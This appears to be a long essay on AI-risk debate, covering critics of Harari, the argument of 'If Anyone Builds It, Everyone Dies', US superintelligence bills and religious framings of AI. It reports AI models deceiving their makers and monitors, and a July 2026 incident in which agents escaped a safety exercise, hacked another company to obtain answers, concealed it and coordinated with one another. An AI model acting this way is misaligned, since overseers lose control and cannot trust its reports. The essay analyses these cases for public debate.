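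Utz criticizes Harari, but he also points out that some reviewers have mocked Harari's accent and "owlish face", and that owls have a long history in antisemitic art. He notes that Harari never wanted to study the past for its own sake. Harari thinks historians should study how things change so that people can choose differently, and he repeatedly says that nothing about AI is inevitable. His warnings are meant to help people avoid disaster, which makes them hard to test, because if no disaster happens, Harari can say that people listened.

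### The charge of paternalism

Libertarians object mainly to Harari's remedies. Pierre Lemieux, the economist who wrote the Econlib article, found Harari's account of the danger more sophisticated than the usual fear of machines. He agreed that people might fall for AI bots as turkeys fall for a hunter's decoys. But he called it a "tragic illusion" that the state would protect people from the robots, because he thought it more likely to use them against anyone who disobeyed. He thought the risk would be much lower if many individuals, companies and institutions had their own AI. He also doubted that machines would approach human intelligence quickly, because human minds and culture had taken hundreds of thousands of years to develop together, but this argument has held up poorly.

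Harari shares some of Lemieux's fear of the state. Much of *Nexus* is about how dictators could use AI, and his remedy is to strengthen institutions that can correct both governments and companies. He also rejects the argument that regulation would help China, because he thinks unregulated AI would cause the kind of chaos that benefits autocrats.

The charge of paternalism applies to some of his proposals more than others. A duty to disclose that a bot is a bot still leaves adults free to confide in it. His demand that bots have no freedom of speech is harder to defend, because a person who uses a bot to publish an opinion does have that freedom. A regulator that must approve each model before release would control what people may use, and a government could abuse that power. Harari would reply that people accept this from drug regulators. Lemieux's fear is more justified for AI than for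 drugs, though, because a government that decides which models may answer questions can also influence the answers.

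## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the US Congress

Harari wants companies to give up the race to superintelligence but does not say who would make them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think governments must force them to stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they call for a worldwide halt to developing more powerful AI, enforced even against countries that refuse to join. They wrote the book partly to reach politicians. In 2026 one member of the US Congress quoted its title in support of a bill to fund AI research, and two others proposed a ban on superintelligence.

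Yudkowsky, who taught himself instead of going to university, has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. MIRI (2025) says it spent about two decades mainly on technical research into building superintelligence safely, and has since turned to warning about its dangers.

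### The argument

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. An AI model starts as a network of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the network predicts text or completes tasks well. Engineers understand the procedure but can explain very little of what the finished numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that companies grow AI rather than craft it. They give the example of Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. xAI blamed instructions it had given the chatbot and removed them. Engineers can influence a model's behavior this way, but doing so does not change what the model has learned.

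Training rewards a model for its behaviour, because nobody can observe its goals. A model that keeps working around obstacles scores better than one that gives up, so training tends to produce systems that behave as if they have goals. But many different goals lead to the same good behaviour while a system is weak and its makers are watching. Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals that happen to emerge are extremely unlikely to match human values.

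Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Bostrom that a superintelligence that did not share human goals could have reason to disempower people even if it did not hate them. They expect it to win any resulting conflict, because it would be better than people at planning, inventing and persuading.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity gets only one chance to build superintelligence safely. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Tests on weaker systems would help only if the stronger system still behaved the same way when it could get away with behaving differently.

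Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must stop work on superintelligence before anyone succeeds in building it. They want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they want governments to be ready to destroy a secret data centre in a country that defies the rules. They might make an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The halt need not be permanent, because their claim covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". If researchers learned to choose a machine's goals reliably, the argument would no longer apply.

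### Gods, a chatbot and a chess program

Yudkowsky and Soares explain much of this through stories. In one, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, gods play a game where each sponsors a kind of living thing. Two million years ago, the god of the early humans announces that the game is almost won. The scorpion-god points out that humans have no armour, claws or poison. "I infect them and they die," says the smallpox-god. The redwood-god cannot see how thinking hard would let an animal produce rocket fuel inside its body.

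The gods look foolish because readers know that people later eradicated smallpox and flew to the Moon. The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks of intelligence as a talent for passing exams, but its outcome, like that of Bostrom's owl story, is decided in advance. It reminds readers that one clever species took over the planet, but that species needed two million years, and no other animal understood what was happening well enough to stop it.

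The book's main comparison is between AI training and evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who join monasteries, use contraception and spend their lives on physics. Someone who knew only what evolution had rewarded could not have predicted any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of a trained AI to be just as hard to predict.

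*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the point with Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and forces them to chat cheerfully all day. The book treats this version as much too simple. If Mink turns out to prefer artificial partners, it kills everyone and builds those instead. If strings of nonsense satisfy it more than conversation does, as opioids satisfy some people more than ordinary pleasures, it spends eternity receiving nonsense. While still weak, Mink tells its makers that it wants good conversations with people, because saying so keeps them happy.

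The comparison with evolution leaves out some advantages that engineers have. They can test a model thousands of times, study its weights, retrain it and reward honesty directly. Evolution involved no such inspection of brains or correction of motives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a capable model will learn to pass the tests. That is possible, but it makes their claim hard to check, because they would not accept good behaviour as evidence of good goals.

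People often ask how exactly an AI would kill everyone, which Yudkowsky and Soares cannot know. They reply that nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but it is easy to predict that it will win. The middle part of the book tells a story about an AI that escapes and destroys humanity, which they stress is only an example.

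The chess analogy is a fair reply to the demand for details, but both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with an extra queen would beat Stockfish, so skill does not overcome every disadvantage, and people start with all the factories, power stations and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the real world has far more unknown moves than a chessboard, and that the Aztecs could not have guessed what a gun does. The dispute is then about the size of humanity's head start, which the analogy cannot settle. That head start is also shrinking as companies give AI agents access to their computers and bank accounts. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, notes that sceptics used to say nobody would be stupid enough to connect such a system to the internet.

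The title matters as much politically as any of the stories. American politicians usually resist limits on AI by saying that China will build it if the United States does not. The word "anyone" makes that reply irrelevant, because it implies that the country that wins the race dies with the rest. The title also states the book's argument in six words, so a politician can use it without reading the book.

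### What the reviewers objected to

*The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* both included the book in their lists of the year's best. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, likened it to a Scientology manual and compared reading it to being stuck in a room with annoying students on their first mushroom trip. His complaint was mostly about the book's manner, which was deliberate. When Alexander was giving out grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups, and MIRI answered that it offered moral clarity. It believed that the public was tired of cautious language and might act on a plain warning. Marche's review suggests that plain warnings also put some readers off.

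Adam Becker, an astrophysicist by training whose own book attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future, made a more serious complaint in *The Atlantic*. He accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but wrote that they offered no scientific case based on evidence. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue from smaller pieces of evidence about how models behave. Some of that evidence has become stronger since Becker wrote. In July 2026 more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents got out of a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. They hid what they were doing and told one another that it was against their supervisors' instructions. This supports the claim that training for success can produce systems that break rules to succeed, but not the claim that they end up with strange goals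 of their own, since the agents were trying to complete the work people had given them.

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had called for a global governing body for AI, reviewed the book in *The Times Literary Supplement*. He found the situation worrying, but much less so than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Many people who fear AI share this objection. Alexander puts the chance of disaster below 25 per cent and guesses that MIRI's estimate is around 95 to 99 per cent.

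An argument with several steps is usually weaker than it seems. If it has five independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the conclusion is only about 33 per cent likely. Alexander accepts this kind of reasoning but thinks it is hard to bring the risk of the worst outcome in the next decade below 5 or 10 per cent. That would be enough to justify expensive safety laws, but less clearly enough to justify bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, which also risks catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs something close to certainty to justify its remedy, and most of the reviewers who took the book seriously were not persuaded of that.

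Clara Collier, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the effective altruism movement, found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing. She thought they had left important premises unexplained and failed to update their views. Yudkowsky formed his main ideas before language models existed, when he expected a machine to improve itself very suddenly. If AI improves gradually instead, researchers can study each generation and correct mistakes before the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that even gradual progress must reach a first system able to kill everyone, and that nobody will have tested a system in that position before. This is logically sound, but smaller steps between systems are less dangerous, because the last safe system would be a better guide to the first unsafe one.

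Steven Levy, in *Wired*, thought the book's plan for preventing the disaster even less likely than the disaster, though he admitted that he could not be sure the book was wrong. Alexander suggests why so many readers stop at that point. People hear many warnings that would change everything if true, about falling sperm counts, dying insects or collapsing birth rates, and most have learned to wait for better proof. He thinks this habit has often served them well. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. But the same habit led experts and journalists to play down Covid while it was still confined to China. A legislator who reads the book has to decide which of these cases it resembles, and the stories about gods and chatbots do not help with that decision.

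### The campaign around the book

MIRI promoted the book as a political campaign. In private meetings in Washington, Soares had noticed that elected officials were willing to listen to blunt talk about extinction, and he told Yudkowsky that the time was right for a book. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written before the book came out, he recalls a dinner at which other guests cautiously suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear materials. An elected official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps within three years. Some politicians were therefore alarmed before the book was published, and their alarm was one of the reasons for writing it.

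Soares used the example to criticise his allies. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill concluded that it had failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought that a bill asking for annual safety reports looked suspicious coming from people who believed everyone might die. He thought politicians mistook it for an attempt by large companies to shut out competitors. He admitted that the evidence fitted both his view and his friend's.

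The publisher, Little, Brown, would count preorders towards the book's first-week sales, so MIRI asked supporters to preorder and held a question-and-answer session for those who did. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* encouraged people to buy five or ten copies for friends but advised against buying copies only to raise sales. One of Soares's colleagues at MIRI also handed out advance copies, much as Rachel Carson's agent had done with *Silent Spring*.

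Soares was most pleased with the response to the book from people who had worked in national security. He approached seven and received strong praise from five. Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised President Obama on nuclear weapons, called the case compelling and urged governments to act together. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that readers did not have to agree with the predictions to find the issue serious. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had set up the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought the proposals deserved consideration. The seventh said they did not have time to read the book.

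These endorsements made a book with an alarming title somewhat harder to ridicule in Washington. But Soares chose whom to ask, and the officials who praised the book had left government. Several members of Congress and their staff praised it in private but declined to do so publicly.

The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI says that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, which MIRI had expected, since it wanted the book to spur people to act. In late 2025, MIRI asked donors for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million. In its appeal, MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but it did not name them, and a charity asking for money has an obvious reason to report such praise. MIRI also cautioned that it was too early to judge the book's impact or to know how much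 of the interest would lead to action.

*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects warnings by American politicians about superintelligence and loss of control. Many of them date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and one politician had already called superintelligence among the largest threats to human existence. The page presents these quotations as grounds for hope. But because politicians were already giving such warnings, a speech about extinction in 2026 is not by itself a sign that the speaker had read the book.

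### Brad Sherman's research bill

Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat from Los Angeles, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it, saying the title told it all. He complained that AI companies were not focusing on the problem the book raised.

Sherman then turned to legislation. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a page from his office, describes a bill that would fund research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to look for ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman compares the "few million" dollars he wants with the trillions the country spends defending itself from China and Russia. The page quotes the book's title as a summary of the risk and says that Sherman developed the bill in consultation with Soares.

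The page names both the book and an author who helped, a documented link that Harari's books lack. It gives no bill number or date of introduction, but Sherman told graduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 14 June 2026 that he had recently introduced the bill. There is no known hearing or vote on it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and Sherman would have to introduce it again.

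On 18 June, Sherman (2026) also proposed adding a statement on AI to a bill of more than a thousand pages that the House Rules Committee was handling. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* called for the government to work with AI companies on research into controlling self-awareness and the other traits. The statement was a "sense of Congress", a non-binding expression of opinion. Another amendment he filed that day listed warning signs, including deception, hacking, AI that improves itself and attempts to avoid shutdown. This list is closer to the technical literature on AI risk than the main bill's language about ambition.

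Rep. Brad Sherman was worried about AI long before the book appeared. His speech at UCLA, reproduced in his office's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), quotes one he gave there in 2005, which predicted that engineers were about three decades from building a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. In 2007 he called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 2008 he held hearings on whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could be a model for controlling it. Soares and Yudkowsky largely avoided political work in those years, so they missed a congressman who already agreed with much of what they believed.

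Sherman's bill also departs from the book. He is concerned about a machine becoming self-aware, a "creature" instead of a tool, while Yudkowsky and Soares think a system could be deadly without any inner experience. At UCLA he called his plan a "small box on top of the big box", with the small one watching the AI for signs of ambition, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to deceive any such monitor. Sherman also regards a pause as unrealistic. He told the graduates that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had lasted six minutes, and that opponents would always say China was going to build the technology anyway.

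The book gave Sherman a memorable title, a reason to raise an old subject again and an adviser for his bill, but it did not persuade him of its remedy. Its authors consider a research programme far too little, although one could still be useful to people who think the authors exaggerate. Sherman also exaggerates when he claims that almost nobody is doing this research, since the leading companies and several governments employ people to study how AI deceives its users and escapes control.

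### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed something much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. On 30 April 2026 he held a livestreamed forum on the existential threat of AI with American and Chinese scientists. According to MIRI's *Announcing*, a newsletter from that summer, he listed experts' warnings and told viewers that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat". He cited nuclear treaties and work on pandemics as evidence that countries could cooperate.

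On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

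The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes an act that would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The act would also stop work on the most advanced AI short of superintelligence until a new federal agency had written safety rules, after which developers would need the agency's approval. The agency would monitor powerful models for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, a term Sanders compares with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. The act would make it US policy to seek similar bans in the rest of the world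 through treaties, alliances and export controls.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the full bill, gives the definition of the superintelligence it would ban: a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both parts would be hard to apply. AI models already do better than most people on many mental tasks, so a court would have to decide which tasks count and how large the advantage must be. And no one can safely wait for a system to demonstrate that it can destroy humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to limit chips, which inspectors can count before anyone has trained a dangerous model. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill avoids some of the difficulty, since it would stop advanced development while the agency worked out the rules.

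The bill can direct American officials to seek an international agreement, but it would stop American companies whether or not China agreed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that a national ban would be a first step at best, because a superintelligence built abroad would kill Americans too. Critics of the bill can use the same point to argue that the United States should not stop alone.

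The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and they had not agreed even on much weaker rules. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Like Sherman's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress acts first. It has attracted some unusual support, though, including from several employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, as did Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the present course would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Sanders held a briefing with experts for other senators on 16 September and attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon.

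The announcement does not mention *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As evidence of the danger, Sanders and Casar cite acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and broken into other firms' systems. They describe the tens of thousands of messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another in July, one of which read "We should obey collective", and note that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what had happened. They also quote promises by all three companies to stop or delay development if their safeguards proved inadequate, and present the bill as a way to make them keep those promises.

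There are indirect connections to the book. Bannon had endorsed it, MIRI had told its supporters about Sanders's forum, and the bill's main idea matches the book's. But the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had tens of thousands of signatures, had called for a prohibition in October 2025, and Sanders could have taken the idea from there or from any of the scientists he consulted. The book may have made a ban sound less extreme by demanding one so insistently, but no document makes it possible to separate the book's effect from that of the statement or the scientists.

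### What else alarmed Congress

Accidents and company announcements explain the timing of the AI bills in 2026 better than any book does. In April, lawmakers met to discuss AI soon after Anthropic said its new Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. According to an account on Representative Min's website, Representative Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether people might be engineering their own destruction. Another member compared the technology with Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

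The Hugging Face incident led within weeks to the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) links the bill to the incident and adds that developers would have to report such events and preserve the evidence. The secretaries of homeland security and commerce and the director of national intelligence could order a shutdown to prevent catastrophic harm. The bill is bipartisan and would require far less than Sanders proposes, so it would probably be easier to pass. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a superintelligence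 would not let anyone use the switch.

A text can still prompt a bill directly, and sponsors sometimes say when one has. Rep. Whitesides's office announced a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, written with the Republican Pat Harrigan, to help the government track how far companies use AI to build new AI. The office presents the bill as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a text published in July. Sanders and Casar made no such statement about any book.

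Jacob Coxon's resignation is a weaker explanation for the Sanders-Casar bill than it may seem. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that public attention to the danger then rose sharply. That attention may have helped the bill get a hearing later in the month. But Sanders had already held his forum on the existential threat in April, and the 3 September announcement does not mention Coxon.

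Senior researchers and executives had been warning about AI for longer. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and that May he, Altman and Amodei signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Both bills draw on such statements. Sherman cites Altman's prediction that AI will soon surpass human intelligence and Musk's support for a pause, while Sanders relies on company leaders' admissions that they do not fully understand their products.

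AI executives are useful witnesses because they seem to be testifying against their own interests. Critics reply that talk of doom is advertising, since it makes the product sound immensely powerful. This suspicion fits a company that warns about its next model and then sells it, but it fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI has no product to sell and wants governments to forbid the companies from making theirs. Since politicians mostly quote the executives, though, the objection applies to much of the evidence they use.

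The documentary *The AI Doc* reached American cinemas in March 2026. Its makers told MIRI that it sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run. Two MIRI staff members appear in interviews in the film, and MIRI, which did not make it, urged supporters to take friends to see it. The audience was tiny compared with that of the 1963 television programme about *Silent Spring*. *The AI Doc* later moved to the streaming service Peacock. Neither Sherman nor Sanders cites the film as a reason for his bill.

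MIRI now uses the book as one part of a larger effort. In 2026 it published an article in *The Hill*, a newspaper for people who work in Congress, and started a daily news service on AI. Soares gave a book talk at Harvard, where a survey recorded the audience's views before and after. This larger effort makes the book's effect even harder to isolate, because a congressional aide may have heard the argument in a film, a podcast and a staff briefing before reading the book, or may never have read it.

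### Britain and Canada

The book has had less influence on the British and Canadian parliaments. In late 2025, a few months after publication, a committee of the Canadian House of Commons invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to testify. The publicity may have helped, but MIRI had also been advising governments on technical questions for some time, including during the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The invitation is evidence of MIRI's standing more than of the book's influence, and no known Canadian bill followed from it.

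In Britain, the most visible effort to interest politicians in superintelligence came from Control AI, a separate campaign group. By December 2025 it had persuaded more than a hundred MPs and peers to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. It recruited them mostly by asking for meetings, and had begun doing so before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. No known British bill names the book or credits its authors with advice, as Sherman's bill does.

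## AI described as god, apocalypse and salvation

Stephen Marche repeated an old complaint, that fear of AI is really a religion, when he compared *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a Scientology manual. Maciej Cegłowski had made it in his 2016 talk against Bostrom's book, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) brought the talk to new readers. Engineers and company founders also use religious words about their own work, with very different meanings. Saying that AI will have the powers of a god is a prediction about machines, while calling the safety movement a sect is a claim about people, which could be true even if their warnings were correct.

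### What the comparisons claim

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, meant the comparison of AI to God literally. In 2015 he founded a church, Way of the Future, to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" (Cheres, Groza and colleagues, *Prompts and Prayers*, 2026). According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving the church and said a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

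Geoffrey Hinton made a weaker claim in August 2025, when he told AP (2025) that AI "really is godlike". He seems to have meant only that it is very powerful, since he wants the public to push politicians to control it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the comparison as a criticism in 2024. He said that when people in the industry talk about building "this one true AI", they almost seem to think they are creating God.

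At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, Elon Musk compared developing artificial intelligence to summoning a demon. Kedmey (2014) reported the remark in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, and Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* gives more of it. Musk recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and added, "Didn’t work out." The image is about the overconfidence of the summoner, who could have chosen not to start. Musk asked for regulatory oversight in the same answer, and helped to found OpenAI the following year.

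The best-known version of AI as a saviour is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's account of the Singularity, a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change everything very quickly. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the term with a gloomier forecast. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Kurzweil was more hopeful in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicting that people would merge with the machines and escape ageing and death. He now expects human intelligence to have multiplied a millionfold by 2045, and when AP asked him whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

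A last judgement sorts people by what they have done. The closest equivalent in the AI debate is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, and few people seem ever to have believed it. His own warnings involve no such judgement. In 2023 he wrote that everyone would die, "including children who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong", a line quoted in *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026).

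The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter, compares company founders to prophets. He told AP that the heads of the four big American AI companies preach four versions of the same gospel, in which AI is so dangerous that "I have to do it and nobody else". His complaint is about authority, because the public has to trust a founder who says he can see what is coming and concludes that he should be in charge of it.

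Cegłowski gave the fullest version of the charge that the safety movement is a sect, under the heading "Religion 2.0". He said believers imagine building something that works exactly like a god, so that even atheists can enjoy the comforts of faith. In his description of their beliefs, the AI is all-powerful, all-knowing and either kind or the Devil, everyone must act now, and the movement needs money. He also listed four routes to immortality through superintelligence: medicine that keeps the body young, scanning the brain, reconstructing the dead from other people's memories, and, if the world is already a simulation, a backup copy. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of existing AI, told AP in 2025 that people often turn to cults when the future seems frightening, and that the believers in AI differ mainly in having billions of dollars.

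### Scholars of religion and technology

Historians connected religion and technology long before ChatGPT. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble traced the connection to the early Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. Noble followed this hope through monasteries, Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI. In SSRC's *Digital intervention*, the introduction to a collection of essays, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen treat AI as the latest stage of the history Noble described. They also point to a more recent source, the mixture of engineering and spiritual experiment in California's counterculture.

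Noble's history explains why engineers might hope for salvation from machines, but it is poor evidence that their machines will fail. The rockets worked even though many of the people he describes had religious reasons for wanting to leave the Earth.

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, made the most exact comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses encouraged persecuted people by promising that a corrupt world would end and a better one begin. Geraci found the same pattern in popular science books by Kurzweil and by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. By his definition, which Lagerkvist and colleagues quote, apocalyptic writers divide the world in two, feel alienated by the division, expect a radically new world that removes it, and say that people will need purified bodies to live there.

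In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and copies it into a computer. The scenario separates a mind that could grow without limit from a body that ages and forgets. The patient feels trapped in the body, and the computer offers a new world and a new body. Saint Paul similarly told the Corinthians that the dead would rise in spiritual bodies.

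Geraci's pattern fits Moravec and Kurzweil very well, but not the warnings of Bostrom or Yudkowsky. If a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody gets a new body and no better world follows, so such a warning is apocalyptic only in the everyday sense of catastrophic. Lagerkvist and colleagues acknowledge that recent talk of doom differs from the hopeful books Geraci studied. Critics who call both kinds of writing apocalyptic conflate a promise of salvation with a prediction of extinction, and often attribute the two to the same people.

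The anthropologist Beth Singler studies how ordinary people talk about AI. In a 2020 article, she examined Twitter posts in which people said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for example because an app had recommended their video or offered them good work. In another study, she contrasted pessimists on LessWrong with transhumanists, who hope to improve or outgrow the human body through technology. The transhumanists she described, at a conference in Britain, expected to overcome suffering and death in space colonies. Singler shows that people use religious language about AI in both hope and despair, but it is much harder to know how many of them mean it. Someone who feels "blessed" by an app may only be using a figure of speech.

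### Prophets and end times

Lagerkvist and colleagues argue that AI leaders draw on "prophetic memory", a store of patterns from the Hebrew Bible that speakers use without knowing it. A prophet appears in a crisis, claims to see what others can't, warns of disaster and shows the way out. They find this pattern in Altman, Musk, Hinton, Harari and others. Their best comparison is between Harari's fear that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" and Jeremiah, who looked at the heavens and saw no light.

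Some of the other evidence is thin. In 2022 Altman told an interviewer that "we'll see" language models in the coming years that would seriously challenge Google's search engine. Lagerkvist and colleagues connect the phrase with two Hebrew titles for a prophet, both of which come from verbs for seeing. They admit that it may sound commonplace but say its significance depends on who uses it. But Altman was making an ordinary business forecast, which came true within a few months, when ChatGPT appeared.

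The theory is also very hard to refute. Harari denies being a prophet, and Lagerkvist and colleagues reply that the prophet Amos denied it too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it are both signs of one, nothing a speaker says can count against the theory. The sample has a similar weakness, because Lagerkvist and colleagues searched for articles that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times". They say they wanted material for interpretation, not a full survey. Their article shows that famous people in AI can sound like biblical prophets, but anyone who warns of a disaster and suggests how to avoid it will sound somewhat like Jeremiah. The idea that an unconscious memory of the Bible causes the resemblance is a conjecture.

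*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), another SSRC essay, divides end-time stories into six stages: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives a warning, a period of suffering begins, humanity is nearly destroyed, a higher power intervenes, and utopia follows. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are the flawed starting point, mass unemployment is the suffering, and the researcher who makes superintelligence safe is the saviour. Thelot infers from the warnings' resemblance to older prophecies that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

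One of Thelot's own examples shows the flaw in this inference. To illustrate how the stages work without God, Thelot mentions a story in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA tested this remedy by crashing a spacecraft into one and changing its orbit. The pattern fits real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so policymakers cannot use it to tell which they are facing. The AI version also combines the hopes of people who want to build superintelligence with the fears of people who want to stop them, so few people believe all six stages.

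End-time stories usually say who will be saved, and Thelot's other, better question is who could afford to upload a mind or leave the planet. This question matters whether or not the technology arrives, because it also applies to ordinary AI systems that already misidentify Black faces or reject disabled job applicants.

### The "GPTheology" study

Cheres and colleagues tried to study religious talk about AI with a much larger sample. They call the treatment of ChatGPT and similar models as semi-divine oracles "GPTheology". They searched six Reddit forums, on AI, Christianity, philosophy, futurology, transhumanism and the Singularity, for phrases on four themes: AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual. The phrases ranged from "worship AI" to "I ask AI for life advice".

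For each theme, the researchers collected the 30 top-ranked posts from the relevant sections, with up to ten comments on each. After removing duplicates and broken entries, they had 2,051 texts. They used a small language model, Llama 3, to extract the religious or spiritual points from each text, which produced 7,857 short statements. A program then repeatedly merged the most similar statements, and the model wrote a summary of each merged pair. This left 29 "trees", each with a general story at the top and the original statements at the bottom. The researchers labelled the main groups with parts of a religion, such as miracles, prophets and life after death.

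The researchers found users discussing the end times, including one who used the phrase "Rapture of the Nerds" and another who warned of a "Cyborg Theocracy". Some users hoped to upload their minds and escape death. Others had fed a dead relative's messages into a chatbot and found it "a blessing" to talk to the imitation. One user joked about being polite to chatbots in order to be spared in the AI revolution. A popular thread in the Christian section suggested that joining human brains to AI could produce the Antichrist.

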